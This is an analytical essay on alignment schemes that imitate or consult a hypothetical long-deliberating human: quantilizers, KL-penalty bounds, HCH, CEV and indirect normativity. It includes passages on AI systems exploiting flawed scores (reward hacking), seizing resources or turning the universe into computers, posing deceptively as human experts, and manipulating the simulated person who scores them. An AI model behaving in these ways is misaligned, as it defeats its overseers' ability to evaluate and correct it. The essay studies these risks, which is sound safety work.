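# Imitating a hypothetical human who has far more time to think

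## What it means to copy a person with more time

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act as a person does, usually from records of that person at work. AI safety researchers took an interest in it because giving a powerful system a goal and letting it search for the best way to reach it, the obvious alternative, can go badly wrong. Goals tend to leave things out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it crashes the market in the process. A system that imitates a careful trader probably won't crash the market.

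A copy inherits the limits of the original. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, doubted that imitation would work for tasks like designing a new type of jet engine. To copy an engineer, a system may need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and learning that model could be harder than learning engineering. Even a perfect copy would have only the ideas that the engineer could reach in ordinary working time, though thousands of cheap copies would still be very valuable.

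Several authors have therefore proposed that the system instead copy a hypothetical person who has a year for each decision, or a thousand years, or an endless supply of identical colleagues to consult. Nobody like this exists, so the system has to work out what such a person would do. They hope the system will have far more than human ability while keeping human intentions.

### The vocabulary, with a contract

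Suppose a bakery asks a lawyer for a contract with its flour supplier. The lawyer is the *demonstrator*, the person, real or hypothetical, whose behavior the system copies. Given an hour, the lawyer fills in names and prices on a standard form and perhaps forgets to say what happens when a harvest fails. Given a year, the same lawyer can read every reported dispute over flour, ask the baker and the miller what worries them, and test each clause against bad cases. No one knows what the lawyer would do with a century. The contract might be the best ever written, but it might also rest on a theory of obligation that the lawyer reached after decades of thought and that no one else can follow. The lawyer with a century is a *long-deliberating demonstrator*, a hypothetical demonstrator with far more thinking time per decision than any real person has.

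A *predictor* assigns probabilities to what the demonstrator would do. For the one-hour lawyer, it might assign 30% to the standard form with a fixed price, 5% to a price tied to the wheat market, and a tiny probability to a draft that cheats the miller. An *imitator* is a system trained to act as the demonstrator would. The simplest way to turn a predictor into an imitator is to sample, which means picking a draft at random according to the predictor's probabilities. If the predictor is perfect, nobody can tell the sampled drafts from the lawyer's own, and they include bad drafts as rarely as the lawyer would write them.

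Sampling gives the bakery work no better than the lawyer's. A designer who wants something better, without a full search for the best conceivable contract, can use the same probabilities as a *base distribution*, a trusted starting point for mild optimization. The standard design is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in 2015. It samples at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution. Suppose a program scores each draft by how much money it should save the bakery. The designer draws a thousand drafts from the lawyer's distribution and picks one at random from the hundred with the highest scores, which approximates a quantilizer with q = 0.1. With q = 1, the result is the same as ordinary sampling. As q shrinks toward zero, the result approaches the highest-scoring draft that the lawyer could conceivably have written.

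A maximizer with the same scoring program searches every possible text and picks whichever one most inflates the score, perhaps one with a clause that bankrupts the miller in the first dry summer. The quantilizer can only produce a draft the lawyer might have written, and a harmful draft is at most 1/q times, here ten times, as likely as it would be from the lawyer.

### Three kinds of extra time

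"More time" can mean three different arrangements, and discussions of these proposals often run them together.

The first kind of extra time is a faster mind in an unchanged world. A year has 8,760 hours, so if the lawyer's mind runs 8,760 times faster than usual, the lawyer gets a year of thought in one hour on the office clock. Fitting a century into an hour takes a speedup of 876,000 times. Nothing else speeds up, so if the miller takes ten minutes to answer an email, the lawyer with a year per hour waits what feels like two months. The lawyer can reason and redraft at leisure but can learn from other people only what an hour allows. Richard Kennaway pointed out in a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that simulating a person faster only gives you the same answer sooner. The answer improves when the deadline is set by the outside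 clock and the fast mind uses all the subjective time before it. This kind of extra time goes most naturally with an *emulation*, a program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would, because an emulation's speed depends on its hardware.

In a different arrangement, the person lives through a long period of thought before answering. The lawyer hears the request, goes away for a year or a century, and comes back with a contract. The outside world either waits or plays no part, since the whole life takes place inside a hypothetical. The designer of that hypothetical decides whether the lawyer has a library, company or the means to run experiments. Christiano's early proposal, indirect normativity, works this way, with an emulated person who has enormous computing power. Taylor and colleagues discussed a much milder version, in which the system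 does what a trusted human would have done "given some time to think about it", which could mean an afternoon.

Finally, a designer can increase the total amount of thought while keeping each sitting short. If 36,500 copies of the lawyer each work for one day, dividing up the job and passing notes, they put in about a century of work. No copy ages more than a day, but no copy has thought about flour contracts for longer than a day either. Christiano's HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is an arrangement of this kind, in which a person can question a perfect imitation of themselves, which can do the same, without end.

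The choice affects safety as well as ability. Someone who lives through the century, at whatever speed, may undergo *value drift*, meaning that what they care about changes in ways their earlier self would not endorse. A lawyer who works for one day has little opportunity for this, though a large group of one-day lawyers can still go wrong in other ways, such as by misreading each other's notes.

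### From extrapolated wishes to imitated actions

The field used the idea of a hypothetical person well before anyone proposed imitating one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the institute that later became MIRI, considered what a superintelligent AI ought to aim at. He started with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. A helper who knows better and gives him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

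Coherent Extrapolated Volition, or CEV, applies this to all of humankind. The AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to their own ideals and had matured further in each other's company, but only where the extrapolated wishes agree with each other and the extrapolation converges. The idea of a long-deliberating demonstrator comes from "thought faster", though the phrase is a little misleading, because Yudkowsky's illustration is about thinking for longer. Someone has an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for getting a banana, and after an extra week of thinking would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also stretched the phrase to cover thinking smarter, with more computing power or more neurons.

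Much of the essay is about what can go wrong when a person is extrapolated too far. If Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, he would need years of education to say how he would want someone to write the code of a friendly AI. Different possible Freds would write different programs after those years, and today's Fred might not recognize any of them. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in the extrapolated wish *spread*, self-contradiction in it *muddle*, and the difficulty of explaining it to the present person *distance*. At short distance Fred agrees as soon as someone explains the wish, at medium distance he needs long education and argument first, and at long distance he finds the wish incomprehensible. For the baker, the one-year contract probably involves only a short distance, but the century contract could involve any distance.

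Yudkowsky's remedy was to make it much easier for our distant future selves to forbid something than to require it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that those selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp. Yudkowsky considered this a fair reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes today, but a poor reason to fill anyone's life with them. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky also ruled out extrapolating the person you would become if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell. Plain imitation has none of these precautions. An AI imitating the lawyer who has a century to think hands over the contract however far it is from anything the original lawyer would understand, and the imagined lawyer has company during that century only if the designer includes it.

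CEV described a goal but not how to write it down. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) precisely specified a similar goal. He said this was not an adequate solution and claimed only that a system pursuing the goal would not obviously bring about something terrible. His short summary, *formalizing value extrapolation*, explains that the reason for using a hypothetical person is that people threatened by catastrophe should spend their effort on surviving and leave what philosophy they can to someone "on a more relaxed schedule".

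Christiano's later work shifted from the values such a person would settle on to what a person would do. Yudkowsky's *Imitation-based agent* (2016) credits Christiano with inventing a design that does nothing but imitate the behavior of a "reference human" as closely as possible. Christiano meant it as the base case for larger schemes in which an AI imitates a person who already has AI help. HCH dates from January 2016, and Taylor presented the quantilizer at an AAAI workshop the same year. One suggested base distribution for the quantilizer weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. The mathematics doesn't require that human to exist, so a designer can also base the distribution on a hypothetical person who deliberates for a long time.

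### Why a human demonstrator looks safe

Christiano gave the basic safety argument for imitation in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, and it is very easy to understand. A "copycat" AI "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to take over the world unless you would in its place.

The post then limits the guarantee to perfect copies. For example, a person might stack blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knock the pile over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does. The person never takes ten seconds to stack them, so the robot's best imitation, by many natural measures of similarity, is to knock the blocks over every time. The same could happen with the century lawyer, since an imitator that cannot reproduce the insight may still reproduce the confident tone.

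In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue from history that copies that do closely resemble a person are probably safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that seized control and let everyone die would differ from real people on both counts, so it would be easy to tell apart from them. Strong pressure to be indistinguishable from people is therefore also strong pressure not to do this.

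This argument seems largely right about ordinary people, but its evidence comes from people who had a few decades to think and spent most of them on other things. Nobody has gained total control, partly because of what people want and partly because of what they can manage before they die. Plenty of conquerors would have liked to go further. Extra time would loosen the second limit, and its effect on what people want is unknown. Few people would accept extinction, but that reflects the values people hold now, after lives of normal length. A commenter in the thread *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that humans may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case imitations of them may not be either. That worry applies here because spending a century alone on one task is an unusual circumstance.

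The quantilizer also depends on ordinary habits. A mild optimizer might meet its target by building a maximizer and delegating the task to it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer avoids this if such delegation counts as bizarre under the base distribution. Delegation would be bizarre for a lawyer with an hour to draft a contract, but it might be sensible for a lawyer with a century, who could spend the first twenty years writing a program to draft it.

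So we can't assume that a person with far more time would be as trustworthy a demonstrator as an ordinary human. Two questions have to be settled first. The first is whether more deliberation raises or lowers the *harm rate*, the probability that an action drawn from the demonstrator is seriously harmful. The second arises because nobody can record the lawyer's century, so a predictor has to work out how it would have gone. Could anything do that without containing an *inner optimizer*, a process inside the predictor that searches for ways to achieve a goal that may differ from accurate prediction?

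## How the demonstrator's harm rate carries over to the system

An imitator that samples from a perfect predictor is exactly as likely to do serious harm as its demonstrator. If the designer uses a program to score the samples and select among them, the harm rate may be higher, because the program may favor harmful samples. The size of the increase depends on how selective the designer is. Extra thinking time can change both the demonstrator's harm rate and the amount of selection the designer needs.

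### Taylor's bound

The actions that a quantilizer keeps had a total probability of q, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to one. An action that had probability D now has probability D/q if it lies wholly above the cutoff, less than D/q if it straddles the cutoff, and zero if it lies below. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so if the harmful actions had a total probability of h (the harm rate), they now have at most h/q.

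The proof assumes nothing about the scoring program, so it holds even if the program was designed badly or by an adversary. It also covers harms of different sizes. If each action's harm is a number that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the demonstrator's.

The worst case can happen. Suppose one draft in a million cheats the miller, and cheating saves the bakery so much money that such drafts always rank highest. With q = 1%, the quantilizer keeps 10,000 of every million drafts, including the one that cheats. It hands over a cheating contract one time in 10,000, which is exactly h/q.

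Taylor also proved that no other method can give a stronger guarantee with so little information. Carey (2019) explains why in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If a method makes some action t times as likely as the demonstrator would, and all the harm lies in that action, then the harm is multiplied by t. A designer who doesn't know where the harm lies therefore has to limit this ratio for every action. Among methods with a limit of 1/q, the quantilizer gets the highest average score.

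The theorem covers only harms. If the lawyer usually adds a clause that lets either side pause deliveries in an emergency, and the scoring program counts the clause as an expense, the quantilizer will tend to drop it. The bound on serious harm still holds, but the bakery loses an unscored benefit. Carey proved that if a score can miss unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, only exact imitation guarantees anything about overall performance.

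Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores, such as one that rewards a hopping robot for leaning forward when the aim is to travel. Ordinary reinforcement learning got high scores but did badly at the real task every time, and the quantilizers beat it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, a car between hills and a pinball game, so selecting for high scores is worth the risk only if the score tracks what the designer wants.

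Best-of-N sampling, a common practical relative of the quantilizer, draws N actions from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest score. The chosen action can be harmful only if at least one of the N draws is harmful, so the chance of harm is at most N times h, a bound similar to the quantilizer's. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that the risk is real because a learned scoring model may be accurate only on typical samples, so the highest-scoring response may be an odd one whose score is too high.

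Actual harm can still be far below the bound, because the bound covers the case where the score used to choose among candidates is as wrong as possible. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot's base policy broke safety limits in 10.3% of runs. For the best of 75 candidates, the bound is above 100% and so rules nothing out. Yet violations fell to between 7.8% and 9.8% in three test conditions, because the score took safety into account. Softer selection, which favors high scores without always taking the top one, lowered them further, to between 5.2% and 8.2%.

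### Letting the demonstrator think longer

Now let T be the demonstrator's thinking time per decision. The harm rate becomes h(T). Let q(T) be the share of the demonstrator's actions that meet some fixed standard of quality, for example a contract that gets the bakery through a failed harvest. If the score ranks drafts by that standard, a quantilizer with q = q(T) returns only drafts that meet it, and its chance of serious harm is at most

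h(T)/q(T).

Suppose an ordinary lawyer does serious harm one time in a million, and 1% of the lawyer's drafts meet the standard. The bound on the system's harm rate is then 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that after a century of thought per contract, the lawyer does serious harm one time in 100,000, and 50% of the drafts meet the standard. The bound is then 1 in 50,000. It is five times lower even though the lawyer is ten times as harmful, because the designer throws away half of the drafts instead of 99%.

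More time lowers the bound if q(T) grows by a larger factor than h(T). In the example, q(T) grows fiftyfold and h(T) tenfold. But q(T) can't exceed 100%, so for a lawyer who starts at 1%, better work can lower the bound by at most a factor of 100. If the harm rate rises by more than that, the extra time raises the bound. The standard for the work also has to stay the same. If a designer instead asks for the best 1% of the century lawyer's drafts, the bound is 1 in 1,000, ten times higher than for the ordinary lawyer.

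The harm rate has two parts that may move in opposite directions. A *slip* is harm that the demonstrator didn't intend and would have prevented if they had noticed it, such as a missing clause that ruins the miller. *Chosen harm* is harm that the demonstrator does knowingly, perhaps out of malice or because they hold a theory that justifies it. If s(T) is the rate of slips and c(T) is the rate of chosen harm, then h(T) = s(T) + c(T). More time to check should reduce slips, though a longer and cleverer contract also has more places for them. Chosen harm may increase if the lawyer's values drift, or decrease because people do some spiteful things in haste. Only evidence about people can settle which effect is larger.

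A little calculus gives the condition for extra time to help. With a prime for the rate of change, the bound falls as long as

c′(T) < −s′(T) + h(T) · q′(T)/q(T).

More thinking improves the bound only if chosen harm rises by less than the fall in slips plus an allowance for the reduced need to select. Both gains are limited, because slips can't fall below zero and q(T) can't rise above one. If chosen harm keeps rising without leveling off, more thinking eventually makes the bound worse.

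Even this may make the long deliberator look safer than they are. The bound is the same for accidental and deliberate harm, but selection by score may remove more of the accidental harm, because many slips also make the contract worse. A lawyer who does harm on purpose after a century's preparation will probably write a contract that is excellent in every other respect, so it will pass.

Suppose that 90% of the ordinary lawyer's one-in-a-million harm rate comes from slips and 10% from chosen harm, while all of the century lawyer's harm is chosen. Suppose also that one slip in ten meets the quality standard and all chosen harm does. The quantilizer's actual harm rate is then about 1 in 53,000 with the ordinary lawyer and 1 in 50,000 with the century lawyer, so the century lawyer's fivefold advantage disappears. If selection removes every slip, the quantilizer is half as likely to cause harm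 with the ordinary lawyer. The comparison could also shift back in the century lawyer's favor, because some slips look like savings. A scoring program that counts only money may well give a higher score to the draft whose author forgot to protect the miller.

### What a KL penalty allows

Developers of language models more often keep a system near its base distribution with a *KL penalty*. If the system takes action a with probability π(a) and the base distribution gives it probability D(a), the penalty is based on the average log-ratio of the two, which is the sum over all actions of π(a) ln(π(a)/D(a)), measured in nats. The system maximizes its average score minus β times this sum, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

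Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy under this rule multiplies each base probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. So actions with a low base probability can become common if they score well enough. A cheating draft with a base probability of one in a million becomes as likely as all the other drafts together if its score beats theirs by 13.8β, since e to the power 13.8 is about a million. A draft a hundred times rarer needs a lead of 18.4β, only a third more.

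*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about a base policy that is a Bayesian guess at how a trusted person would act. Cohen and colleagues write that a KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if the base policy makes them unlikely. This is true of outcomes that the base policy makes impossible, because giving any probability to one of those makes the KL divergence infinite, but it is too optimistic for outcomes that are merely rare.

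To find the worst case, suppose the designer allows a total of B nats, and sort all actions into harmful and harmless. The base distribution gives the harmful group probability h, and the optimized system gives it p. Merging actions into groups can only reduce the KL divergence, so the two groups alone must satisfy

p ln(p/h) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − h)) ≤ B.

Above p = h, the left side increases with p, so the largest p the budget allows is the single value above h at which the two sides are equal. A system reaches this value by scaling up the probability of every harmful action by one factor and scaling down the probability of every harmless action by another. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same equation to find a worst-case probability in a different setting.

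A quantilizer is a fair comparison because its divergence from the base distribution is at most ln(1/q), which is about 1 nat when q = 37%.

| Demonstrator's harm rate | Worst case with a budget of 1 nat | Worst case for a quantilizer with q = 37% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.8% | 1 in 37,000 |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 1 in 370,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 6.8% | 1 in 37 million |

With h at one in a million, the worst case under the KL budget is about 35,000 times worse than the quantilizer's. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the system's probabilities and the demonstrator's, so a system can stay close to the demonstrator on most occasions and use nearly the whole budget on the few where it does something terrible. Making harm a hundred times rarer adds only 4.6 to the logarithm on those occasions. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves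 more generally that, under a fixed KL budget, the highest possible probability of a rare action shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(1/h). The same paper shows that the worst case shrinks like the square root of h if the limit is instead on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself. With a limit of 1, the worst case is about 1 in 1,000 for h at one in a million, and 1 in 10,000 for h at one in 100 million.

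Under a KL budget, lowering the demonstrator's harm rate reduces the system's worst-case harm probability very little, but shrinking the budget reduces it a lot. A more thoughtful demonstrator therefore helps mainly by allowing a smaller budget. By the two-group inequality, the smallest budget with which a system can always meet the quality standard is ln(1/q(T)), which is 4.6 nats for the ordinary lawyer in the invented example and 0.7 nats for the century lawyer. At those budgets, the worst-case harm probabilities are about 38% and 8.6%, so the century lawyer is again the safer choice, but nobody should accept either risk.

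These are the worst things the budget permits, and an optimizer will do them only if harmful actions score far above the rest. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when that happens in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are not rare enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite a KL penalty but are no more useful than the base model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can make the policy more useful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed. A program that scores contracts might not be, particularly on contracts unlike those it was trained on, which a century of thought might well produce.

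Best-of-N sampling avoids much of the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest average reward any policy can reach at each level of KL divergence, and finds in experiments that best-of-N closely tracks this limit. A designer can thus get nearly all the reward a given divergence allows and still limit the harm to N times h.

The system's harm rate also depends on how many separate choices it makes. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system writes a contract in ten steps and selects from the best 10% at each step, it can be ten billion times as likely as the lawyer to produce a particular sequence of steps. If it selects only once, among finished contracts, it is at most ten times as likely as the lawyer to produce any particular contract. A designer whose demonstrator deliberates for a century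 should therefore treat the deliberation and the resulting contract as a single action.

### When the demonstrator always gives the same answer

Selection only helps if there are different options to choose from. A very good predictor may be able to predict a person's actions with near certainty, and a very thorough thinker may be especially predictable. While the one-hour lawyer writes whatever comes to mind first, the century lawyer may consider every draft the one-hour lawyer could have written and settle on the same contract each time.

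Suppose the century lawyer would write one particular contract 99.9% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 50% returns that contract almost every time, whatever its score. With q = 0.1%, it can instead return one of the other drafts if they score higher, but these may be the predictor's mistakes rather than anything the lawyer would write. In that case, the quantilizer could make each mistake up to a thousand times as likely.

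This affects the meaning of q(T). "Half of the drafts meet the standard" could mean that the lawyer writes a mixture of good and mediocre drafts for each bakery, or that the lawyer always meets the standard for half of the bakeries and never for the other half. In the second case, a quantilizer can't help the bakeries whose drafts fall short, because drawing another draft gives the same contract again. The harm rate is ambiguous in the same way. A rate of one in 100,000 might mean a tiny risk for every bakery, or certain harm to one bakery in 100,000.

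A possible reply is that people leave many things undone only by accident. Someone who could have followed any of several plans usually followed the first one they thought of, rather than considering and rejecting the others. A designer could therefore vary the demonstrator's starting point in trivial ways and collect the results. The predictor could predict what the lawyer would write after seeing the options in a different order, in a slightly warmer room, or with a random word in mind. This would produce a range of drafts that all come from the lawyer. Some variations would distort some decisions, as a change in temperature would distort a decision about whether to wear a jacket, but a designer can choose different variations for different tasks.

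The reply works well for an hour of thought but less well for a century. If long thought corrects for accidents, the lawyer ends up with the same contract whether the room was warm or cold, and the variety disappears again. There will be plenty of variety if long thought magnifies accidents, but a random word on the first morning may determine which theory of obligation the lawyer holds at the end. Some of those theories may be dangerous, and a scoring program that rates the resulting contracts highly will select them.

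Losing variety does no damage if the lawyer settles on a good contract. Then q(T) is close to one and the designer can simply imitate the lawyer, with a harm rate of h(T). But if the lawyer settles on a mediocre or harmful contract, drawing more samples will not fix the problem.

### Selecting harder or choosing an abler demonstrator

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, argues that a quantilizer has little safety advantage over the model that supplies its base distribution once the two are equally powerful. For a model trained on human text, sampling once gives the work of a typical person, which is fairly safe but won't solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Sampling many times and keeping the best gives stronger work, but it selects outputs to which the model assigns low probability. These might come from a biologist more able than any alive, or from a deceptive AI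 posing as one. Repeated sampling is also expensive, since keeping the best of a thousand samples provides only about ten bits of selection, and a larger model might do better for the same money.

A commenter on the essay replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than full optimizers when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, and that nobody meant them to be safer than generative models. This seems right and fits the arithmetic, since for a fixed base distribution, selection can only raise the guaranteed limit on harm above h. But a designer who needs work of a certain standard can instead replace the demonstrator with one who meets the standard more often. The ratio h(T)/q(T) compares the two options, and in the invented example replacing the demonstrator is better.

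The designer still has to obtain the abler demonstrator's distribution. The easy way is to ask a text model for the work of a lawyer who has thought for a century. Carey points out in a short online note that prompting is itself a kind of quantilizing, with q equal to the likelihood that a human would write that prompt. Suppose one human text in a million begins with such a prompt, and one in a million is seriously harmful. Then h/q is one, so the low rate of harm in human writing guarantees nothing about what the model will write as that lawyer.

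## One person thinking for centuries or running at high speed

A prompt asking for the work of a lawyer who has thought for a century doesn't specify where the lawyer spent that time or with whom. Christiano's 2012 proposal specified these details for a person with unlimited time. Christiano took the proposal's name, *indirect normativity*, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as any attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

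### From a brain scan to a goal

The proposal starts with a mathematical description of one person's brain. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, researchers collect detailed data on a real volunteer, such as brain scans, and define the person as the simplest system that matches the data. This definition specifies the system without anyone having to find it, just as "the smallest prime with a billion digits" specifies a number nobody has calculated. Christiano thought the brain's delicacy would help, though it might seem like an obstacle, because a small error would make the model behave wrongly and the data would quickly rule it out.

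The definition then connects the person to an imaginary computer with unlimited power, where they can type in programs and read the results. This computer is easy to define, either as a Turing machine with an input tape or as a version of Python with unlimited memory. However, the person might start a program that never finishes. A rule could stop any program after a million years, but Christiano wanted the person to be able eventually to run programs for any length of time, so the cutoff can't stay fixed forever.

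The person has as much time as they want. Christiano expected them to first program a very pleasant place to live, and then some company, which might be copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Then they would work out what should be done.

At the end the person outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The AI can affect the result even though the calculation is fixed, because the person can use the unlimited computer to simulate the AI and the world it acts in, and choose the number according to what the AI does. Christiano hoped this would give the person detailed control. For instance, the person could reward the AI for replacing itself with a quite different kind of agent.

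The real AI only has to estimate how the calculation would come out, without ever running any of it, much as people guess what they will think tomorrow. It might reason that hardly anyone would give a high number to a world full of torture, and avoid torture on that basis.

One critic doubted that an AI could get even this far. Suppose the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain scans, which is a short code computed from them that is very hard to reverse, and an instruction to search all possible scans for the one that matches. It still defines the same person, and we can still tell that this person would probably condemn torture. An AI that has only the definition can't tell unless it can break the hash. The critic suspected that raw brain scans would be almost as opaque to an AI without the computing power to model a brain. Christiano replied that the AI could notice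 how well people predict each other and borrow their models, or simply ask them. The critic wondered what it would ask, since nobody has a formal definition of torture. Language models have since learned a great deal from text about what people condemn, so borrowing people's models now looks feasible. The AI would still have to recognize that the person they are describing is the one in the definition.

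Before the AI has good estimates, it might also seize resources at everyone's expense, because resources help with almost any goal, or turn the universe into computers to calculate the answer. Another participant in the discussion replied that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. That seems right if the AI learns about people at least as fast as it learns about power, but the definition doesn't require it to.

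### A goal to pursue or a person to copy

Indirect normativity uses a long-deliberating person differently from imitation. Suppose the person in the definition is the bakery's lawyer. Under indirect normativity, the lawyer works out how to score the AI's actions but never has to write the contract, and the AI searches for whatever would score highest. An imitator instead produces the contract that the lawyer would have written.

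The limit of h/q on harm therefore doesn't apply to indirect normativity. An AI that maximizes the lawyer's number can do things the lawyer would never have done or thought of, so the miller's protection depends on the quality of the lawyer's final judgment. That judgment should be much harder to fool than a program that scores contracts by the money they save, because the lawyer can examine the simulated consequences for as long as necessary. But the judgment has to hold up under a search for the outcome the lawyer rates highest, whereas producing a contract by imitation involves no such search.

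Mistakes also spread differently. Suppose the lawyer's long deliberation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in a dangerous theory. Under indirect normativity, the AI has that same chance of applying the dangerous theory to every decision it ever makes. If an imitator instead samples a new century of deliberation for each contract, about one contract in a thousand would be dangerous, and someone might notice the first one and turn the system off. This advantage disappears if the lawyer reaches the same theory every time.

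Imitation, however, requires much more from the predictor. An AI with a goal can be confident that the lawyer would condemn fraud without being able to predict any sentence the lawyer would say. For this reason, Christiano later described an AI's reasoning about such people as very abstract. An imitator has to predict the actual clauses, including any that depend on an idea the lawyer has in year 73.

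### Life inside the definition

In 2012, a reader raised a practical objection, comparing the proposal to a kidnapping. If someone put you in a box for the rest of your life to answer one moral question with an obvious answer, such as whether to cure a man of cancer, you might become resentful, develop a mental illness after the first ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. A simulated copy of your brain would feel the same, and nobody knows how to remove only the parts responsible for boredom and resentment. Entertainment might distract you from the question or change your values, and if the simulation ended as soon as you answered, you might think mostly about your approaching death.

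Christiano replied that it was wrong to picture the person in a box, because the person has unlimited computing power and would use it to make life pleasant and sociable. This answers much of the objection, but the person still has to get through the first weeks alone with only a terminal.

Confinement affects some people much more than others. In the Mars-500 experiment, which ended in 2011, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. One reported symptoms of depression in most weeks, while two showed no signs of distress. A designer could look for someone like those two. But a century is about 70 times as long as the experiment, and the crew had each other for company and knew when they would get out.

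Christiano's answer is less useful for imitation. A lawyer with an unlimited computer could do almost anything with it, so a designer who wants a predictable lawyer will probably leave the computer out. The designer then has to decide what else the lawyer will have during the century, perhaps colleagues, a garden and holidays, and the predictor has to work out how the colleagues would behave too. If the lawyer becomes bitter anyway, the contract will include harm that the lawyer chose to put there.

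The same reader thought that complete control over one's surroundings would be dangerous in itself. Someone might begin by creating an attractive companion and end up directly stimulating their own pleasure, leaving the problem unsolved indefinitely. This is one of the milder failures for an imitator, since a lawyer who wastes a century on pleasure but still meets the deadline probably hands in something like the one-hour contract. But Christiano's version has no deadline, and a person who never outputs a number leaves the AI with no goal, or with whatever default the designer chose.

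Early choices could also matter a great deal, because the person has to build an environment from scratch and each decision affects the person who makes the next one. The reader compared this to taking an untested psychedelic drug. Another critic pointed out that anyone who wants company must design a society of emulations, keep it productive, and guard both it and themselves against value drift. The critic thought this was far too hard for one person.

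In a later exchange about a similar plan, in which an AI protects a group of people in a sealed box and asks them after 100 years what to do next, Christiano argued that the people need only make some progress toward becoming smarter while keeping their values. They can leave the remaining questions for another 100 years. He thought even one person thinking for a day would be a reasonable start. His opponent replied that the people must eventually solve the hardest philosophical problems, and must not use their enormous power until they know how to use it safely. Christiano thought many people would vote for another century in the box if life there kept improving, with the box growing over time into something like a small city and then a small country.

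This makes the plan more attractive, but it relies on people being able to stop and reconsider. The bakery wants a single contract at the end of the century, so a lawyer who isn't ready still has to hand something over. A designer could at least let the lawyer answer "I don't know yet" and have the system use the one-hour contract in that case.

Christiano himself raised the further problem that people given an infinitely powerful computer will realize they are in a hypothetical situation, because no such computer exists. He said this discovery would change his views about how much hypothetical people matter. Another participant worried that if our real values are partly selfish, the simulated people may instruct the AI to look after them instead of us.

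The discovery could do as much damage to an imitated lawyer. A lawyer who works out that there is no bakery may stop caring whether the miller goes bankrupt, or may write a contract meant to impress whoever reads the result. Telling the lawyer that everything is real works only until the lawyer checks, and a century leaves plenty of time for that. Almost ten years after the original proposal, Christiano said that he was "scared about very alien humans", partly because they may behave strangely and an AI would find them hard to reason about. His newer version relied on people who live in the real world under an AI's protection, and who ideally can't be told apart from people who will actually exist. For the same reason, imitating a lawyer who spends an ordinary year in an ordinary town is safer than imitating one who spends a century with a magic computer.

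### When the AI has a stake in the answer

An AI trying to get a high score would benefit if the simulated person chose an easy standard. The AI can't influence a hypothetical person directly, but if that person simulates the AI while deciding what to value, what the AI does or would do becomes part of the person's evidence. The AI can then choose its behavior to influence the decision. One critic considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

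The obvious defense is for the person to make decisions without looking at the AI or taking any input from it. Another participant called this the reverse of the usual problem of keeping an AI in a box, since here the people must keep the AI out. The defense can't last, because the person eventually has to look at what the AI does in order to score it. Christiano thought the people inside could decide when they understood enough to look safely, and could watch the AI reasoning about them. That seems reasonable if they have had thousands of years to prepare, but not if they look out of curiosity in the first month.

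Other agents might interfere too. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already warned about definitions that pick out a person by the simplest program that fits some data. If the universe has a short description, the simplest program may describe the whole universe and so isolate nothing about the person. Worse, an agent with far greater resources could simulate the experiment and control its result, perhaps by altering the person's surroundings without the person noticing. Changes to the definition may fix some of these problems but don't appear to solve them in general.

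A person with an unlimited computer could also be blackmailed, since they can study distant agents closely enough to learn of their threats. One critic raised a related argument with Christiano and reported that Christiano considered it serious. Yudkowsky responded that blackmail endangers many AI designs, whether or not they use indirect normativity.

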